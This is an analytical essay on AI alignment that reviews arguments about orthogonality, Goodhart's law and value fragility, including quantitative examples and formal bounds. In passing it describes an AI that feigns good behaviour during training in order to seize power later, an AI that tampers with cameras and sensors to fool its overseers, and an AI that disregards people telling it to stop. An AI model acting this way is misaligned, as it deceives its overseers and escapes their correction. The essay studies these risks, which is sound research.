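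A numerical example shows how a random goal can differ from one close to human values. Suppose a goal consists of a hundred yes-or-no settings, human values are one particular combination, and each wrong setting removes 4% of the possible value, so that nothing is left after twenty-five mistakes. A goal chosen by tossing a coin for each setting will get about fifty wrong, and fewer than one such goal in ten million would have any value. A goal with one wrong setting would still deliver 96% of the value. If any mistake instead destroyed all the value, the goal with one mistake would also be worthless. Random goals are almost always worthless under either rule, so showing that they are bad doesn't establish which rule is closer to the truth.

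Some of the confusion comes from the word "orthogonal", which many people take to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that very few combinations of goal and intelligence are impossible, which is what he argues, or that learning how intelligent an agent is gives almost no information about what it wants. People who read it the second way may then treat a future AI as a random draw from an enormous space of goals.

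Someone who suspected that many people misunderstood the thesis ran two informal online polls in the effective altruism community, where it is well known. In one poll, 14 of 16 respondents said that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Somebody then pointed out that "no relationship" could mean that neither logically implies the other, which is close to what Bostrom wrote. In the other poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 respondents chose options about what is theoretically possible, but an early comment may have influenced them. With so few answers and conflicting results, the polls cannot show how common the misunderstanding is.

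Even if intelligence and goals were completely uncorrelated, that would not make an AI's goals random. A person's language is hard to guess from their height but usually easy to guess from where they grew up. Similarly, the methods and aims of an AI's builders could help predict its goals.

### If orthogonality is false

The opposite mistake is to treat an argument against orthogonality as an argument against fragility. Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them, and some realists argue against orthogonality on that basis. They expect a mind far more intelligent than the best human mathematicians to discover many kinds of truth, including that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and then to pursue pleasure.

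Bostrom had allowed for this. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be excellent at planning and lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. Arbital adds that a paperclip maximiser only needs to work out how many paperclips each plan would produce, which is a purely factual question, and never whether paperclips are worth making.

A realist can answer that arguments from the vast number of possible minds would equally prove that some brilliant mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that this objection works against merely counting minds, but distinguishes beliefs from goals. An agent that thinks the sky is green has a reason to look and correct its belief if it is wrong, but an agent that wants paperclips has no reason to let an observation change what it wants, since that would not produce more paperclips. This is a good reply to anyone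 who thinks moral knowledge is like knowledge of the weather, but it will not persuade a realist who thinks that understanding what is good already includes wanting it.

If the realists are right and every sufficiently intelligent AI ends up wanting what is objectively good, orthogonality is false, but value may still be fragile. Whether people would like what such an AI does depends on how closely the objective good matches human values. If pleasure is the only objective good, the AI might fill the universe with pleasant experiences and leave out real friendship, which many people would consider a terrible loss. If the match is close but imperfect, the size of the loss depends on whether value is fragile.

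The realist argument could bear on fragility in one way. If engineers made a small mistake in an AI's goals, the AI might correct it as it became more intelligent. Value would then be robust to changes in the goals an AI starts with, even if it was fragile to changes in the goals it ends up with. This would help only if the AI corrected itself before it did anything irreversible, and if its corrections led to values that people share.

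Other critics of orthogonality do not rely on moral facts. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, builds on Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, which denies that agents divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. An agent has to describe what it wants in terms of the things it thinks exist, and better science can change what it thinks exists. For example, someone who believes that staying the same person means keeping the same atoms will have to reconsider after learning how often the body replaces them. If this happens to agents generally, intelligence and goals will be related, though different agents may still end up with different goals.

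Obliqueness is mainly a problem for the strong form of the thesis. It gives no reason to believe that value is robust, and it may make fragility a more serious worry. An AI could start with a perfect copy of human values and revise them as it learned, in ways people would not have chosen. If value is fragile, even a small revision of that kind could be disastrous.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor and argues that the revisions have a direction. It accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality. But it argues that a powerful paperclip maximiser would have to keep translating between its best physics and a rough human idea of a paperclip, while a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid this work. It predicts that such rivals would win, so competition would favour AIs whose goal is greater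 intelligence.

Several people on LessWrong replied that this is not an objection to orthogonality, even in the strong form. They took the strong form to describe what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and said that nobody thinks every goal is equally likely to survive competition. One of them added that people who consider alignment hard already worry about keeping a goal stable while an AI's picture of the world changes. Another doubted that such changes alter goals much, since physics students don't usually lose their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics. The author answered that taking a course does not make a student orders of magnitude more intelligent.

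A commenter on the essay questioned whether competition rewards intelligence at all. The commenter argued that ants are very successful without much intelligence, and that small programs that copy themselves using few resources and adopt each other's techniques might outcompete more intelligent ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

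The author thinks the crucial objection is that a paperclip maximiser might need to win only once, because it could destroy its rivals before selection had time to act. The author replies that keeping control of so much territory would still demand more and more intelligence. That is probably true, but the AI could increase its intelligence in order to protect its paperclips. Once its rivals were gone, there would be little selection against the goal itself, except perhaps among the AI's own descendants.

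The essay treats value fragility as a separate objection, and handles it more carefully than many defenders of orthogonality do. The author largely grants that human values are fragile, but is much less willing to grant that every kind of value is. On this view, a future without humans could still be rich in understanding and beauty. Someone judging by that standard might welcome a future others would consider an almost total loss. They would disagree about what makes a future good, but could still agree about how much of what humans value would survive a given change in an AI's motives. An AI that mainly wants greater intelligence also has values far from human ones, so even a wonderful future under its control would be no evidence about what happens when an AI's values are only slightly wrong.

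## 2016 to 2018: Goodhart's law restated for optimisers

Orthogonality leaves open what happens when an AI's goal is almost right. Goodhart's law seems more relevant to that question because it concerns measures that usually agree with the real goal. It began as a remark about central banking. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that his work at the Bank of England around 1970 found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue that it could lift its direct controls on lending and rely on interest rates instead, and a new policy followed in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's chosen main indicator, though it held up for a narrower measure.

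Goodhart noticed something similar in most developed countries. The relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank preferred. He wrote this in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. He attributes the British failure mainly to a change in how banks behaved. Once they were free to compete, they offered so much interest on large deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. The Bank's goals stayed the same while a formula it relied on stopped working, so the failure didn't come from anyone having slightly wrong values.

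### Goodhart's Curse

Around 2016 Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law with a result from decision analysis and called the combination Goodhart's Curse. Let V be what people really value and U the proxy that an AI maximises. He argued that a powerful search for high U will tend to end up at options where U overstates V. This can happen even if the AI isn't looking for loopholes, because an option can score high through real value or through error in U, and a search for high scores favours both.

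He borrowed the optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it will usually turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average, because overestimated options are more likely to come top. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often whoever overestimated the item most. The effect grows with the number of options. If every option is really worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of one, the highest of three estimates will be about 0.85 on average, and the highest of thirty about 2.

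Someone can overestimate an option and still be right to choose it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes this point about decision trees. A person who takes the better-looking branch at each stage may be deciding as well as the evidence allows, but will still overestimate the value of the whole tree.

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value can choose badly when some estimates are much noisier than others. Yudkowsky gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, with a typical estimation error of $2, and five lose $20 each, with a typical error of $100. A losing action will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten, so the agent would do worse than one that picked at random.

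Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates before comparing them, using Bayesian methods that give noisy estimates less weight. Suppose the agent knows how noisy each estimate is, and that the noisy actions are worth about −$5 on average, give or take $15. An estimate of $96 for one of the noisy actions would then raise the agent's expectation only from −$5 to about −$3, and it would choose one of the $10 actions instead. Yudkowsky accepts that this works if the agent's assumptions are right, but he worries that they may contain mistakes too, and that a search over enough options will find those mistakes.

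Yudkowsky has a similar worry about an AI that treats U only as its best guess about V, because the programmers still have to define what the AI is guessing at. He imagines that they define it by reference to human brains. While the AI is young, it is unsure what brains want, so it listens when somebody tells it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and becomes certain that, under the definition it was given, it should feed people heroin. It then learns nothing relevant from people shouting "stop!" The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI was cautious only while it was unsure how to apply it.

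Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had convincingly set out the conditions under which Goodhart's Curse applies. Ten years later, Neth still found it "not entirely clear what the problem is" when people maximise proxies. Part of the difficulty is that proxies fail for several reasons.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, proposed four such mechanisms. David Manheim helped him write them up in more detail, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2018). Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cannot act on the real goal directly and has to use a metric.

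**Regressional** failure occurs when the proxy is the goal plus noise. Height is a rough guide to basketball ability, but the tallest person in a crowd is probably not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because selecting on an inexact measure always means selecting partly for its errors.

**Extremal** failure occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Taller people are usually better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes the usual relationship was only an approximation, like a straight line drawn through part of a curve. In other cases the process behind it changes, as with wind speed, which has a different relationship with altitude above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

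**Causal** failure occurs when an intervention changes the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a planner might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds many in one area, the windmills will alter the wind and the model will no longer apply.

**Adversarial** failure involves another agent with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a story that may not be true, in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, people responded by breeding them, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

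These categories overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant warn that they do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. The British banks, for instance, were both responding to a new policy and pursuing their own profits. In a discussion of *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim said that he and Garrabrant had thought the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work.

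### More selection on a noisy proxy

In the regressional case, let U = V + noise, where V and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Suppose an option scores 4 on U. Because V and the noise have the same distribution, each contributes 2 on average, so the expected value of V is 2. More generally, the expected V is U multiplied by V's share of the total variance. If the noise had three times the variance of V, a score of 4 would mean an expected V of only 1.

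Anyone who expected a V of 4 from that option would be disappointed. A higher score is still better, since an option that scores 6 has an expected V of 3. The table shows average results for an agent that picks the option with the highest U from larger and larger sets, when V and the noise each have a variance of one.

| Options searched | U of the chosen option | V of the chosen option | Highest V available |
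| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the agent searches more options, U overstates V by more, and the agent's choice falls further short of the best option. But searching a million options still yields about three times as much V as searching ten. However many options it searches, the agent gets about 71% of the V it would get by selecting on V itself.

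One critic of the classification doubted that the original law was about anything like this. The doubt is reasonable, because the trend relating U to V never changes. Each extra point of U goes with an extra half point of V on average, whether the score is 1 or 6.

The calculation assumes that bad options have no larger errors than good ones. Yudkowsky's ten actions violate this assumption, so selecting on the estimates does harm there. The result also depends on the shape of the noise, and theorems from the 2020s show what happens when very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

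### From failing proxies to ruinous values

Yudkowsky calls Goodhart's Curse one of the main reasons to expect tiny mistakes in an AI's goal to cause failures when the goal is strongly optimised. Put briefly, the argument is that proxies fail under strong optimisation, so slightly wrong values are disastrous. The table is a counterexample, because U contains an error for almost every option, yet V keeps rising however hard the agent selects.

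Causal failures also give the argument little support. They often come from a mistaken belief about how the world works, and the agent's motives may be exactly right. The planner with too many windmills, for example, wanted electricity. Tampering with a metric also tends to leave the goal about as well achieved as before. If a teacher changes the grades in the register, the pupils know as much as before, although the register is now useless for finding out what they know.

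Adversarial failures can be disastrous, but how bad they are depends on what the other agent wants. For example, an AI might behave well during training only so that it can seize power later. Whether its rule would be terrible or merely disappointing depends on its goal and on how sensitive the future is to flaws in that goal, which the argument was supposed to establish.

Extremal failure is the most promising variant for someone who wants to defend fragility. An agent with an accurate picture of the world and no opponents can still reduce V by successfully pursuing U. Suppose the options are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, and U is the number itself. V is the same as U, except that at 1,000 it is zero. The correlation between U and V is about 0.994, but an agent that maximises U will choose 1,000 and get a V of zero. If it instead picked at random from the eleven highest numbers, its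 average V would be about 904. The agent's goal is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how hard it optimises.

That example puts the one bad option where a maximiser will find it. A more natural example limits which combinations of U and V are possible. Let U and V again be normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that U² + V² cannot exceed 25. Selecting for U helps at first, and when U is 3, V averages about 2.4. But when U is 4.8, V cannot exceed 1.4, and when U reaches its maximum of 5, V must be zero. The agent has then lost all its gains on V, but it has done no worse than picking at random, because the average V was zero to begin with. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on how bad the average option is.

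It is also unclear what "slightly wrong" means. The AI that covers the universe in smiley faces has motives very unlike a human's. A proxy can give the right answer in every familiar case and still differ greatly from the values it stands for. One commenter on Goodhart's Curse guessed that an AI maximising a friend's values would do much less damage, because friends recognise the same good things and differ mostly over how much each one matters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later discussed extremal Goodhart in relation to differences between people.

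### The reverse Goodhart problem

In *The reverse Goodhart problem* (2021), Armstrong separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that maximising U will not raise V as much as maximising V would, which is true more or less by definition. The second is that as an agent keeps increasing U, V will rise more slowly and eventually fall. Armstrong argues that this is false for many pairs of U and V.

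He takes any U and V for which it is true and defines a new set of values, V′ = 2U − V. Suppose U and V both start at 10, so V′ does too. When the agent has raised U to 14, V has reached only 12, but V′ is 16. By the time U is 20, V has fallen to 4 and V′ has risen to 36. Somebody whose true values were V′ would be very pleased with an AI that maximised U.

V′ is also about as complex as V. To turn a program that calculates V into one that calculates V′, one only has to add a line of arithmetic and the program for U, which is short because proxies are usually simple. The same steps lead back from V′ to V. Both sets of values have U as their proxy, but one does badly when an AI maximises U and the other does extremely well. If human values are like V, that must be because of some further fact about them.

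Armstrong suggests that value fragility may be this fact. He also thinks that fragility and Goodhart effects might both be much weaker if people described their values using different underlying variables, such as ones that each fall when any of several goods runs short. If fragility is the only reason to expect human values to behave like V, then it is circular to use Goodhart's law as evidence that value is fragile.

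In one of Armstrong's more natural examples, a person wants to maximise V but gives an AI the logarithm of V as its goal, so V grows faster and faster as the proxy rises. A commenter objected that an AI maximising the logarithm would take the same actions as one maximising V, at least when outcomes are certain, so the faster growth only reflects the choice of units. The commenter offered V = X² + Y instead, with X as the proxy. If someone has ten units of effort to divide between X and Y, moving the first unit from Y to X leaves V at 10, but moving the last one raises it from 82 to 100. X therefore becomes a better guide the further one pushes it, much as practising an expert strategy may not help a beginner until they are good at it.

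Most critics objected that Armstrong had cheated in defining V′ by building the proxy into the values it was supposed to stand for. If U is GDP and V is human flourishing, V′ is "twice GDP minus human flourishing", and nobody wants that. In real life people start with something they care about and then look for a proxy. As one critic put it, "you don't get the luxury of drawing your bullseye after you shoot". This is a good reason to think that reverse Goodhart cases are rare, but it does not answer Armstrong's point about complexity, because it relies on how people choose proxies rather than on how long a description their values have.

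The same critic compared choosing a proxy to aiming a rifle, which helps in judging how much harm a failure does. Suppose a shot loses one point for every inch it lands from the bullseye, and the sights point one inch too far to the right. As shots move in from the left, they approach the bullseye, then move away from it over the last inch before the point of aim. Goodhart's law applies over that inch, and the shooter loses at most one point to it. The critic thought that disaster comes from forgetting a whole dimension, as if the shooter had aimed perfectly but fired a bullet that never stops. Later theorems about missing attributes concern a similar mistake.

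Another reply was that Goodhart's law describes what people have observed, since proxies have gone wrong in many fields once they became targets and nobody reports the opposite. The commenter allowed for exceptions when a proxy is very close to the goal, or when people have little reason to game it, as with age limits for senior discounts. But the record may be biased, because institutions have less reason to report a target that worked unexpectedly well than one that failed. Many of the known failures also involve people gaming a rule, which is weak evidence about an AI whose own final goal is slightly wrong.

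The most careful reply was an attempt to repair the law. Its premise was that two quantities will be unrelated unless there is a good reason for them to be related. A powerful optimiser usually takes the world far outside the range of past experience. If U and V are linked only because they went together within that range, the link should disappear and V should fall back to its average. GDP and human flourishing are linked only in this way. An object's mass and its number of protons and neutrons are not, because physics keeps them together under almost any conditions except the creation of a black hole. The welfare of the worst-off person and average welfare also stay linked, since the average can never be lower than the minimum. Armstrong called these distinctions useful.

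The repaired law provides the best available argument that Goodhart's law leads to a terrible outcome. Very few arrangements of matter contain anybody, so if V fell back to its average over all of them, almost nothing of value would remain. But this argument applies only when U and V have no deeper connection. Two versions of human values that differ only in how much weight they give to friendship have nearly everything in common, so there is good reason to expect an outcome that scores very highly on one to do fairly well on the other. For values that close, the repaired law gives no reason to expect failure by default, and one has to examine the particular difference.

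## 2019 to 2021: fragility defined as the sensitivity of outcomes

Each of the futures in Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* lacks one value entirely. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, asked in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) whether an AI that learned its values from data would omit a value in this way. She accepted that its values would not match human ones exactly, but she doubted that even the slightest mismatch would make people lose everything.

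Grace compared values to faces. A person who writes a description of a face and then draws from it might forget to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many photographs makes different kinds of error, and its faces usually still look very much like faces. Grace guessed that learned values would be slightly off in the same way. She also thought that people could write a much better description by hand than the usual stories suggest, because a hundred people could spend a hundred years on the real thing, while a writer might spend only an hour imagining how a careless programmer would fail.

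Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argued that Yudkowsky had shown only that value does not survive losing one of its components entirely, which implies little about smaller changes. She compared leaving out boredom to leaving the nose out of a face, as a child might when drawing from memory, and noted that almost none of the computer-generated portraits she had looked at were misshapen. She did not know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and asked whether an AI was supposed to ruin the cosmos by valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy.

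This is a fair criticism of the 2009 examples, but learning from data can also leave a value out. Suppose every happy person in the training data is also conscious. Nothing in the data then separates happiness from its outward signs, and the system could end up placing no weight on consciousness even after a million examples. A face generator that imitates photographs will reproduce nostrils even if nobody tells it they matter, but an AI that looks for new ways to get a high score isn't protected in this way from leaving out something important.

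### The most face-like face

A commenter on Grace's 2019 essay proposed testing the comparison by searching for the image that a network rates as most cat-like and seeing whether people recognise it as a cat. If they did, the best possible world according to a learned model of human values might be a good one too. The commenter then found an article on visualising what networks respond to, which reported that such searches usually produce noise and meaningless fine patterns.

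Nate Soares of MIRI made the same objection to Grace's 2022 essay, and asked people to wake him "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Someone replied that nobody uses face generators that way, and that asking one for its most typical face produces an ordinary face. Others answered that an AI trying to improve the world would not look for a typical outcome, just as someone who wants to write a very good essay does not aim for the most typical one.

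Another objection was that an agent need not look for whatever most strongly activates its concepts. People who want friends don't generally look for whatever would most strongly trigger their friend-detecting instincts. An agent might use its concept of a good outcome to choose among plans it found in some other way, without ever searching for strange ones.

How reassuring the portraits are therefore depends on how the AI chooses its plans.

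### Time to correct mistakes

Grace also doubted that an AI would take over the world quickly and then keep its values forever. She agreed that imperfect values would be a big problem in that case, but she did not think they would obviously destroy all value. If AI systems instead become a large part of the economy while people go on changing and replacing them, the outcome depends on how fast people correct mistakes compared with how fast AI's influence grows.

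She pointed out that the world is already full of people, companies and political processes whose aims differ from what most people want, and that laws, social pressure and individual campaigners counter them. She found this situation fairly alarming, but it was not obvious to her that imperfect AI would make it worse. Even if people corrected AI too slowly and its values became permanent, those values might by then be good enough to produce a wonderful future, though not the best one.

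One commenter replied that today's safeguards work because no one is powerful enough to ignore them. For example, no government has eliminated dissent and no army has stopped terrorism. The commenter expected this to change if a single actor became more powerful than most others combined, even through gradual steps that each seemed worthwhile. This is a serious objection to relying on correction forever, but it concerns how much power an AI will have, not how far its values are from human ones.

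Another commenter worried about an AI that hides its real goal during training. Training normally keeps a system's goal near the intended one by penalising bad behaviour. An AI that behaves well only to pass training will avoid the penalties whatever its goal is, so that goal may end up far from human values. Grace accepted in 2022 that this would make the difference between the AI's goal and human values unacceptably large. But this is a reason to expect large errors, and people can worry about it without believing that small errors are disastrous.

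### What counts as close

The highest-rated comment on the 2019 essay was by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He thought Grace had oversimplified the argument for fragility, because "distance" between two sets of values has no fixed meaning. The sentences "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by only one letter but mean very different things. Similarly, two outcomes that are close together in a network's internal representation may look very different to people. Value might be robust to changes that people consider small but fragile to changes that are small by the AI's measure. Wentworth added that value is definitely fragile under many mathematically simple measures of distance, and that nobody knows which measure is right.

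Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning is good at learning such measures. Simple hand-written rules for recognising images or speech also break easily, but trained networks recognise both well. The usual counterexamples are adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. Shah blamed these on poor data. He expected a system that could also touch things, hear them and see how they respond to its actions to form concepts much closer to human ones. He did not claim that this would teach it human values, and said he did not know what data would.

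Wentworth replied that a network can make excellent predictions while still grouping things differently from people. Even if its concepts did match human ones, he did not see how anyone could check. He compared safety research to designing the world's largest bridge. Even if most earlier bridges had stayed up, an engineer would still want to simulate the new one, because nobody can safely extrapolate from smaller bridges. Shah said he was trying to predict what would happen, which was a separate question from whether anyone could guarantee it.

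Both positions are reasonable, but only Shah's was a direct answer to Grace. If nobody can tell whether a learned set of values is close enough, that is an excellent reason not to give unlimited power to an AI that has them. But this uncertainty doesn't make small errors any more harmful, and the values may in fact be close enough.

Shah accepted that things were reasonably likely to go badly if someone froze an AI's learned values and then made it much more capable, but he expected the AI to keep learning. He also preferred an AI that tries to help people to one that guesses their values and maximises them. A personal assistant, for example, can help an employer without a full account of the employer's values. Wentworth thought aiming for helpfulness only moved the difficulty, since helping someone requires an idea of what it means for a person to want something.

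Steve Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, suggested that an AI might not need accurate values if it respected people's wish to stay in control. Such an AI would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could stop a bad plan even if the AI had become extremely powerful very quickly. Outcomes would then depend heavily on that one value and less on most of the AI's others. This helps only if respect for human control is easier to get right than the other values, and if the AI would not persuade people to agree to its plans.

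Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, was not fully convinced by the argument from complexity and fragility either. He worried more that people do not know their own values, especially in unfamiliar future situations, and an AI cannot copy values that nobody has worked out yet. He also doubted that people have settled preferences about how to deliberate about values, which some people suggest an AI should learn instead. He thought deciding which kinds of deliberation are good enough would be a large and very hard project in philosophy and social science.

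Dai's worry would remain even if value turned out to be robust. Measuring the kind of shortfall Grace was discussing requires a standard, and if people's values on reflection depend on how the reflection goes, there may be several standards that rank futures differently. He also worried less about imperfect AI being worse than today's institutions than about humanity missing its last good chance to do much better.

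### Turner's definition

About a year later Alex Turner, then writing a doctoral thesis on AI alignment, reviewed Grace's essay and the discussion beneath it. He thought the essay was valuable but that people had been arguing about an underspecified question. He defined value fragility as how robust the value of outcomes is to perturbations in key actors' motives, "given certain dynamics".

The definition explains how people who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether value is fragile. Suppose two people agree that an AI with a particular error in its values would ruin the future if it ruled alone but do little harm if people could keep correcting it, and that correction is more likely. If one pictures the AI ruling alone and the other pictures the future they both expect, the first will say value is fragile and the second will say it isn't, though neither is mistaken about AI or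 value.

Turner gave the example of two people, one who expects a single all-powerful maximiser to appear suddenly and one who expects specialised AI services with reasonably good incentives to spread gradually. They disagree about dynamics, but they might agree completely on how bad a given error would be in each situation.

He proposed that people replace the yes-or-no question with three others:

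- Given fixed dynamics, which perturbations do great harm?
- Given a fixed set of perturbations, which dynamics keep the harm small?
- What kinds of system will people end up building if nobody intervenes?

Grace's comparison with faces is mostly about the perturbations that training is likely to produce. Her point about correcting mistakes is about dynamics. So is Byrnes's suggestion, because an AI that asks permission lets people influence what happens next. Turner thought Byrnes's comment deserved more attention than it received. On Turner's reading, people who control such an AI still shape the future and now hold the AI's power.

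The definition does not mention AI, so the key actors could be a government, a religious movement or a few large companies, and one can ask how much worse the future would be if any of them cared slightly less about honesty. Turner also read Yudkowsky's 2009 claim as not specific to AI. On this reading, a future must inherit human values from something that shapes it, which could be humanity as a whole, people using AI as a tool, or kindly aliens. The claim does not imply that anyone will write down a utility function, give it to a maximiser and run it.

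Turner used the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media to illustrate the effect of dynamics. If a society had learned to manage the effects of machine learning before adopting recommender systems, its members might have given up less of their attention and control. The same error in training a recommender would then have mattered less.

He also gave a short argument for the original claim. A good world needs resources such as matter and energy, and most goals are best achieved by using those resources for something else. If nothing steers the future towards human values, very little of what people value is likely to remain. This is a good argument about futures shaped by goals unrelated to human ones. But an agent with slightly altered human values would have many of the same uses for resources as people do. The argument includes no estimate of the loss in that case,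 which is the case Grace asked about.

Turner supported the need for steering with a result he had recently proved. In the standard mathematical model of an agent acting over time, an agent that has no idea what the true goal is cannot guarantee more than half of the achievable value. For example, if either apples or bananas are worthless and the agent must commit to one fruit without knowing which is worthless, tossing a coin gets half the achievable value on average, and no other rule guarantees more.

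### The loss as a formula

Turner and Wentworth arrived at a formal version in the comments on the review. Let W be the set of outcomes an agent can reach. V(w) is the real value of an outcome w, and U(w) is the score that the agent gives it. Call the outcome with the highest score a, and the outcome with the highest real value b. The agent brings about a, so the value lost because it has the wrong goal is

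**V(b) − V(a)**

Outcome value is fragile to the change from V to U if this loss is large. If actions have uncertain results, the same definition applies to expected values.

Now suppose that U and V differ by at most ε at every reachable outcome. Three steps give a limit on the loss.

1. V(a) is at least U(a) − ε, because the agent overrates a by at most ε.
2. U(a) is at least U(b), because a has the highest score.
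3. U(b) is at least V(b) − ε, because the agent underrates b by at most ε.

Together, these imply that V(a) is at least V(b) − 2ε, so the loss is at most 2ε. For example, suppose b is worth 10, a is worth 8.2, and errors can be as large as 1. If the agent scores b at 9 and a at 9.2, it will choose a and lose 1.8. With errors of that size, it can never lose more than 2. Turner mentioned the same limit in his review for an agent that collects a reward at each time step, where the loss is at most 2ε per step.

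The proof does not depend on how many outcomes there are or how thoroughly the agent searches them, so extreme optimisation does no extra harm if the errors really are small everywhere. In the earlier example of Goodhart's law with normally distributed noise, searching more options turned up larger and larger errors, but here the errors stay small however many options the agent searches. The proof does not depend on the length of V's description either. However complex human values are, an agent whose scores were never wrong by more than one point on a scale from 0 to 100 would still deliver at least 98 points when the best reachable outcome is worth 100.

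Conversely, if an agent loses some amount of value, its overrating of a and its underrating of b must add up to at least that amount. An agent that loses all 100 points must misjudge at least one of those two outcomes by 50 or more. By this measure, Yudkowsky's mind without concern for consciousness is far from human values, which supports Grace's view that deleting a value is not a small change.

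But only the errors at a and b matter. An AI could be exactly right about every outcome people have ever seen and still choose a terrible one that it badly overrates. A reply to Grace's 2022 essay on the AI Alignment Forum raised this objection. It accepted that human values are not fragile to errors that are small everywhere, and gave the same kind of bound. But it predicted that training would produce goals that are nearly right in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. For example, an AI that learned its goal from human approval might give its highest rating to an outcome in which it has tampered with every camera and sensor, so that people wrongly believe all is well.

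By this stage the two sides agreed on more than they had in 2019. Both accepted that errors would be harmless if they were small everywhere. They disagreed about whether training would leave large errors in places that a capable AI would find. Grace observed that more data makes a learned model more accurate, but the data come mostly from familiar situations. Later theorems dealt with errors that are small only on average.

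The bound limits the loss of value but not how different the future will look. Suppose the best reachable future, full of music, is worth 100, and another, full of gardens but without music, is worth 99. An error of one point could make an agent choose the gardens. Every detail of the future would then depend on a tiny difference in motives, but its value would hardly change. Imagining how strange an AI's future might be therefore doesn't show that much value would be lost.

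### Steep and flat directions

Wentworth also sketched a model of which changes matter most. Near the best outcome, V may fall steeply in some directions and gently in others. The model approximates V by a quadratic function around its maximum and finds the directions in which the curvature is largest and smallest. If the agent can move the world only in the flat directions, any nearby outcome it can reach will be almost as good as the best, but if it can move the world in the steep directions, a goal that shifts its preferred outcome that way will lead to a much worse outcome.

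Suppose the value of an outcome is V = 100 − 50x² − 0.5y², where x and y measure how far the outcome is from the best one in two respects. For example, x might concern how much freedom people have and y the average size of their gardens. V is much more sensitive to x than to y. Starting from the best outcome, an agent that changes x by one unit lowers V from 100 to 50, while one that changes y by one unit lowers it only to 99.5. An agent that could change only y, and by at most one unit, could not lower V by more than 0.5, whatever its goals.

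Whether mistakes about steep directions are the more dangerous ones depends on how one measures a mistake. Suppose the agent has the right values except that it gets one extra point of score for each unit of x. V falls so quickly along x that the agent moves only 0.01 units before moving further stops being worthwhile. If it instead gets one extra point for each unit of y, it moves a whole unit.

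| Change to the agent's goal | How far the agent moves the world | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its preferred outcome shifts by one unit along x | 1 unit | 50 |
| Its preferred outcome shifts by one unit along y | 1 unit | 0.5 |
| It gains one extra point per unit of x | 0.01 units | 0.005 |
| It gains one extra point per unit of y | 1 unit | 0.5 |

The steep direction is a hundred times worse than the flat one when the change is a fixed shift in the preferred outcome, but a hundred times better when the change is a fixed bonus. The agent still cares strongly about x, so a small bonus changes x only slightly. The table does not contradict Wentworth's statement, which covers only changes that move the preferred outcome along a steep direction. It does illustrate his earlier point about distance, since V and the agent's powers are the same in every row.

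*Formalizing the fragility of values* describes a wider class of goals for which small changes have small effects. If an agent's values resemble a smooth bowl, with the best outcome at the bottom, slightly changing the numbers that define the bowl moves the bottom only slightly. The essay does not suggest that all value systems are like this. It predicts that a significant fraction of the approximate goals an AI might actually end up with would be catastrophic, and that another significant fraction would lead to a good outcome.

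Wentworth said his model had "a very long list of problems", including that a quadratic approximation is reliable only near the best outcome. Yudkowsky's ruined futures are far from that outcome, and the curvature near it doesn't show whether value falls sharply farther away. The model is most useful for the small errors Grace had in mind, and it gives some support to her view that many of them would do little harm.

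### Separating perturbations from dynamics

Turner and Wentworth disagreed about how much of the surrounding situation the question should include. Wentworth preferred to abstract away the dynamics, so that he could study the fragility of human values once and reuse the answer for many different futures. Someone who expected a sudden takeover would use a measure of distance based on which outcomes the AI regards as similar, while someone who expected competition among companies run by AIs might use one based on which outcomes are similarly profitable. The details of each future would affect the analysis only through the choice of measure and the set of outcomes the agent could reach.

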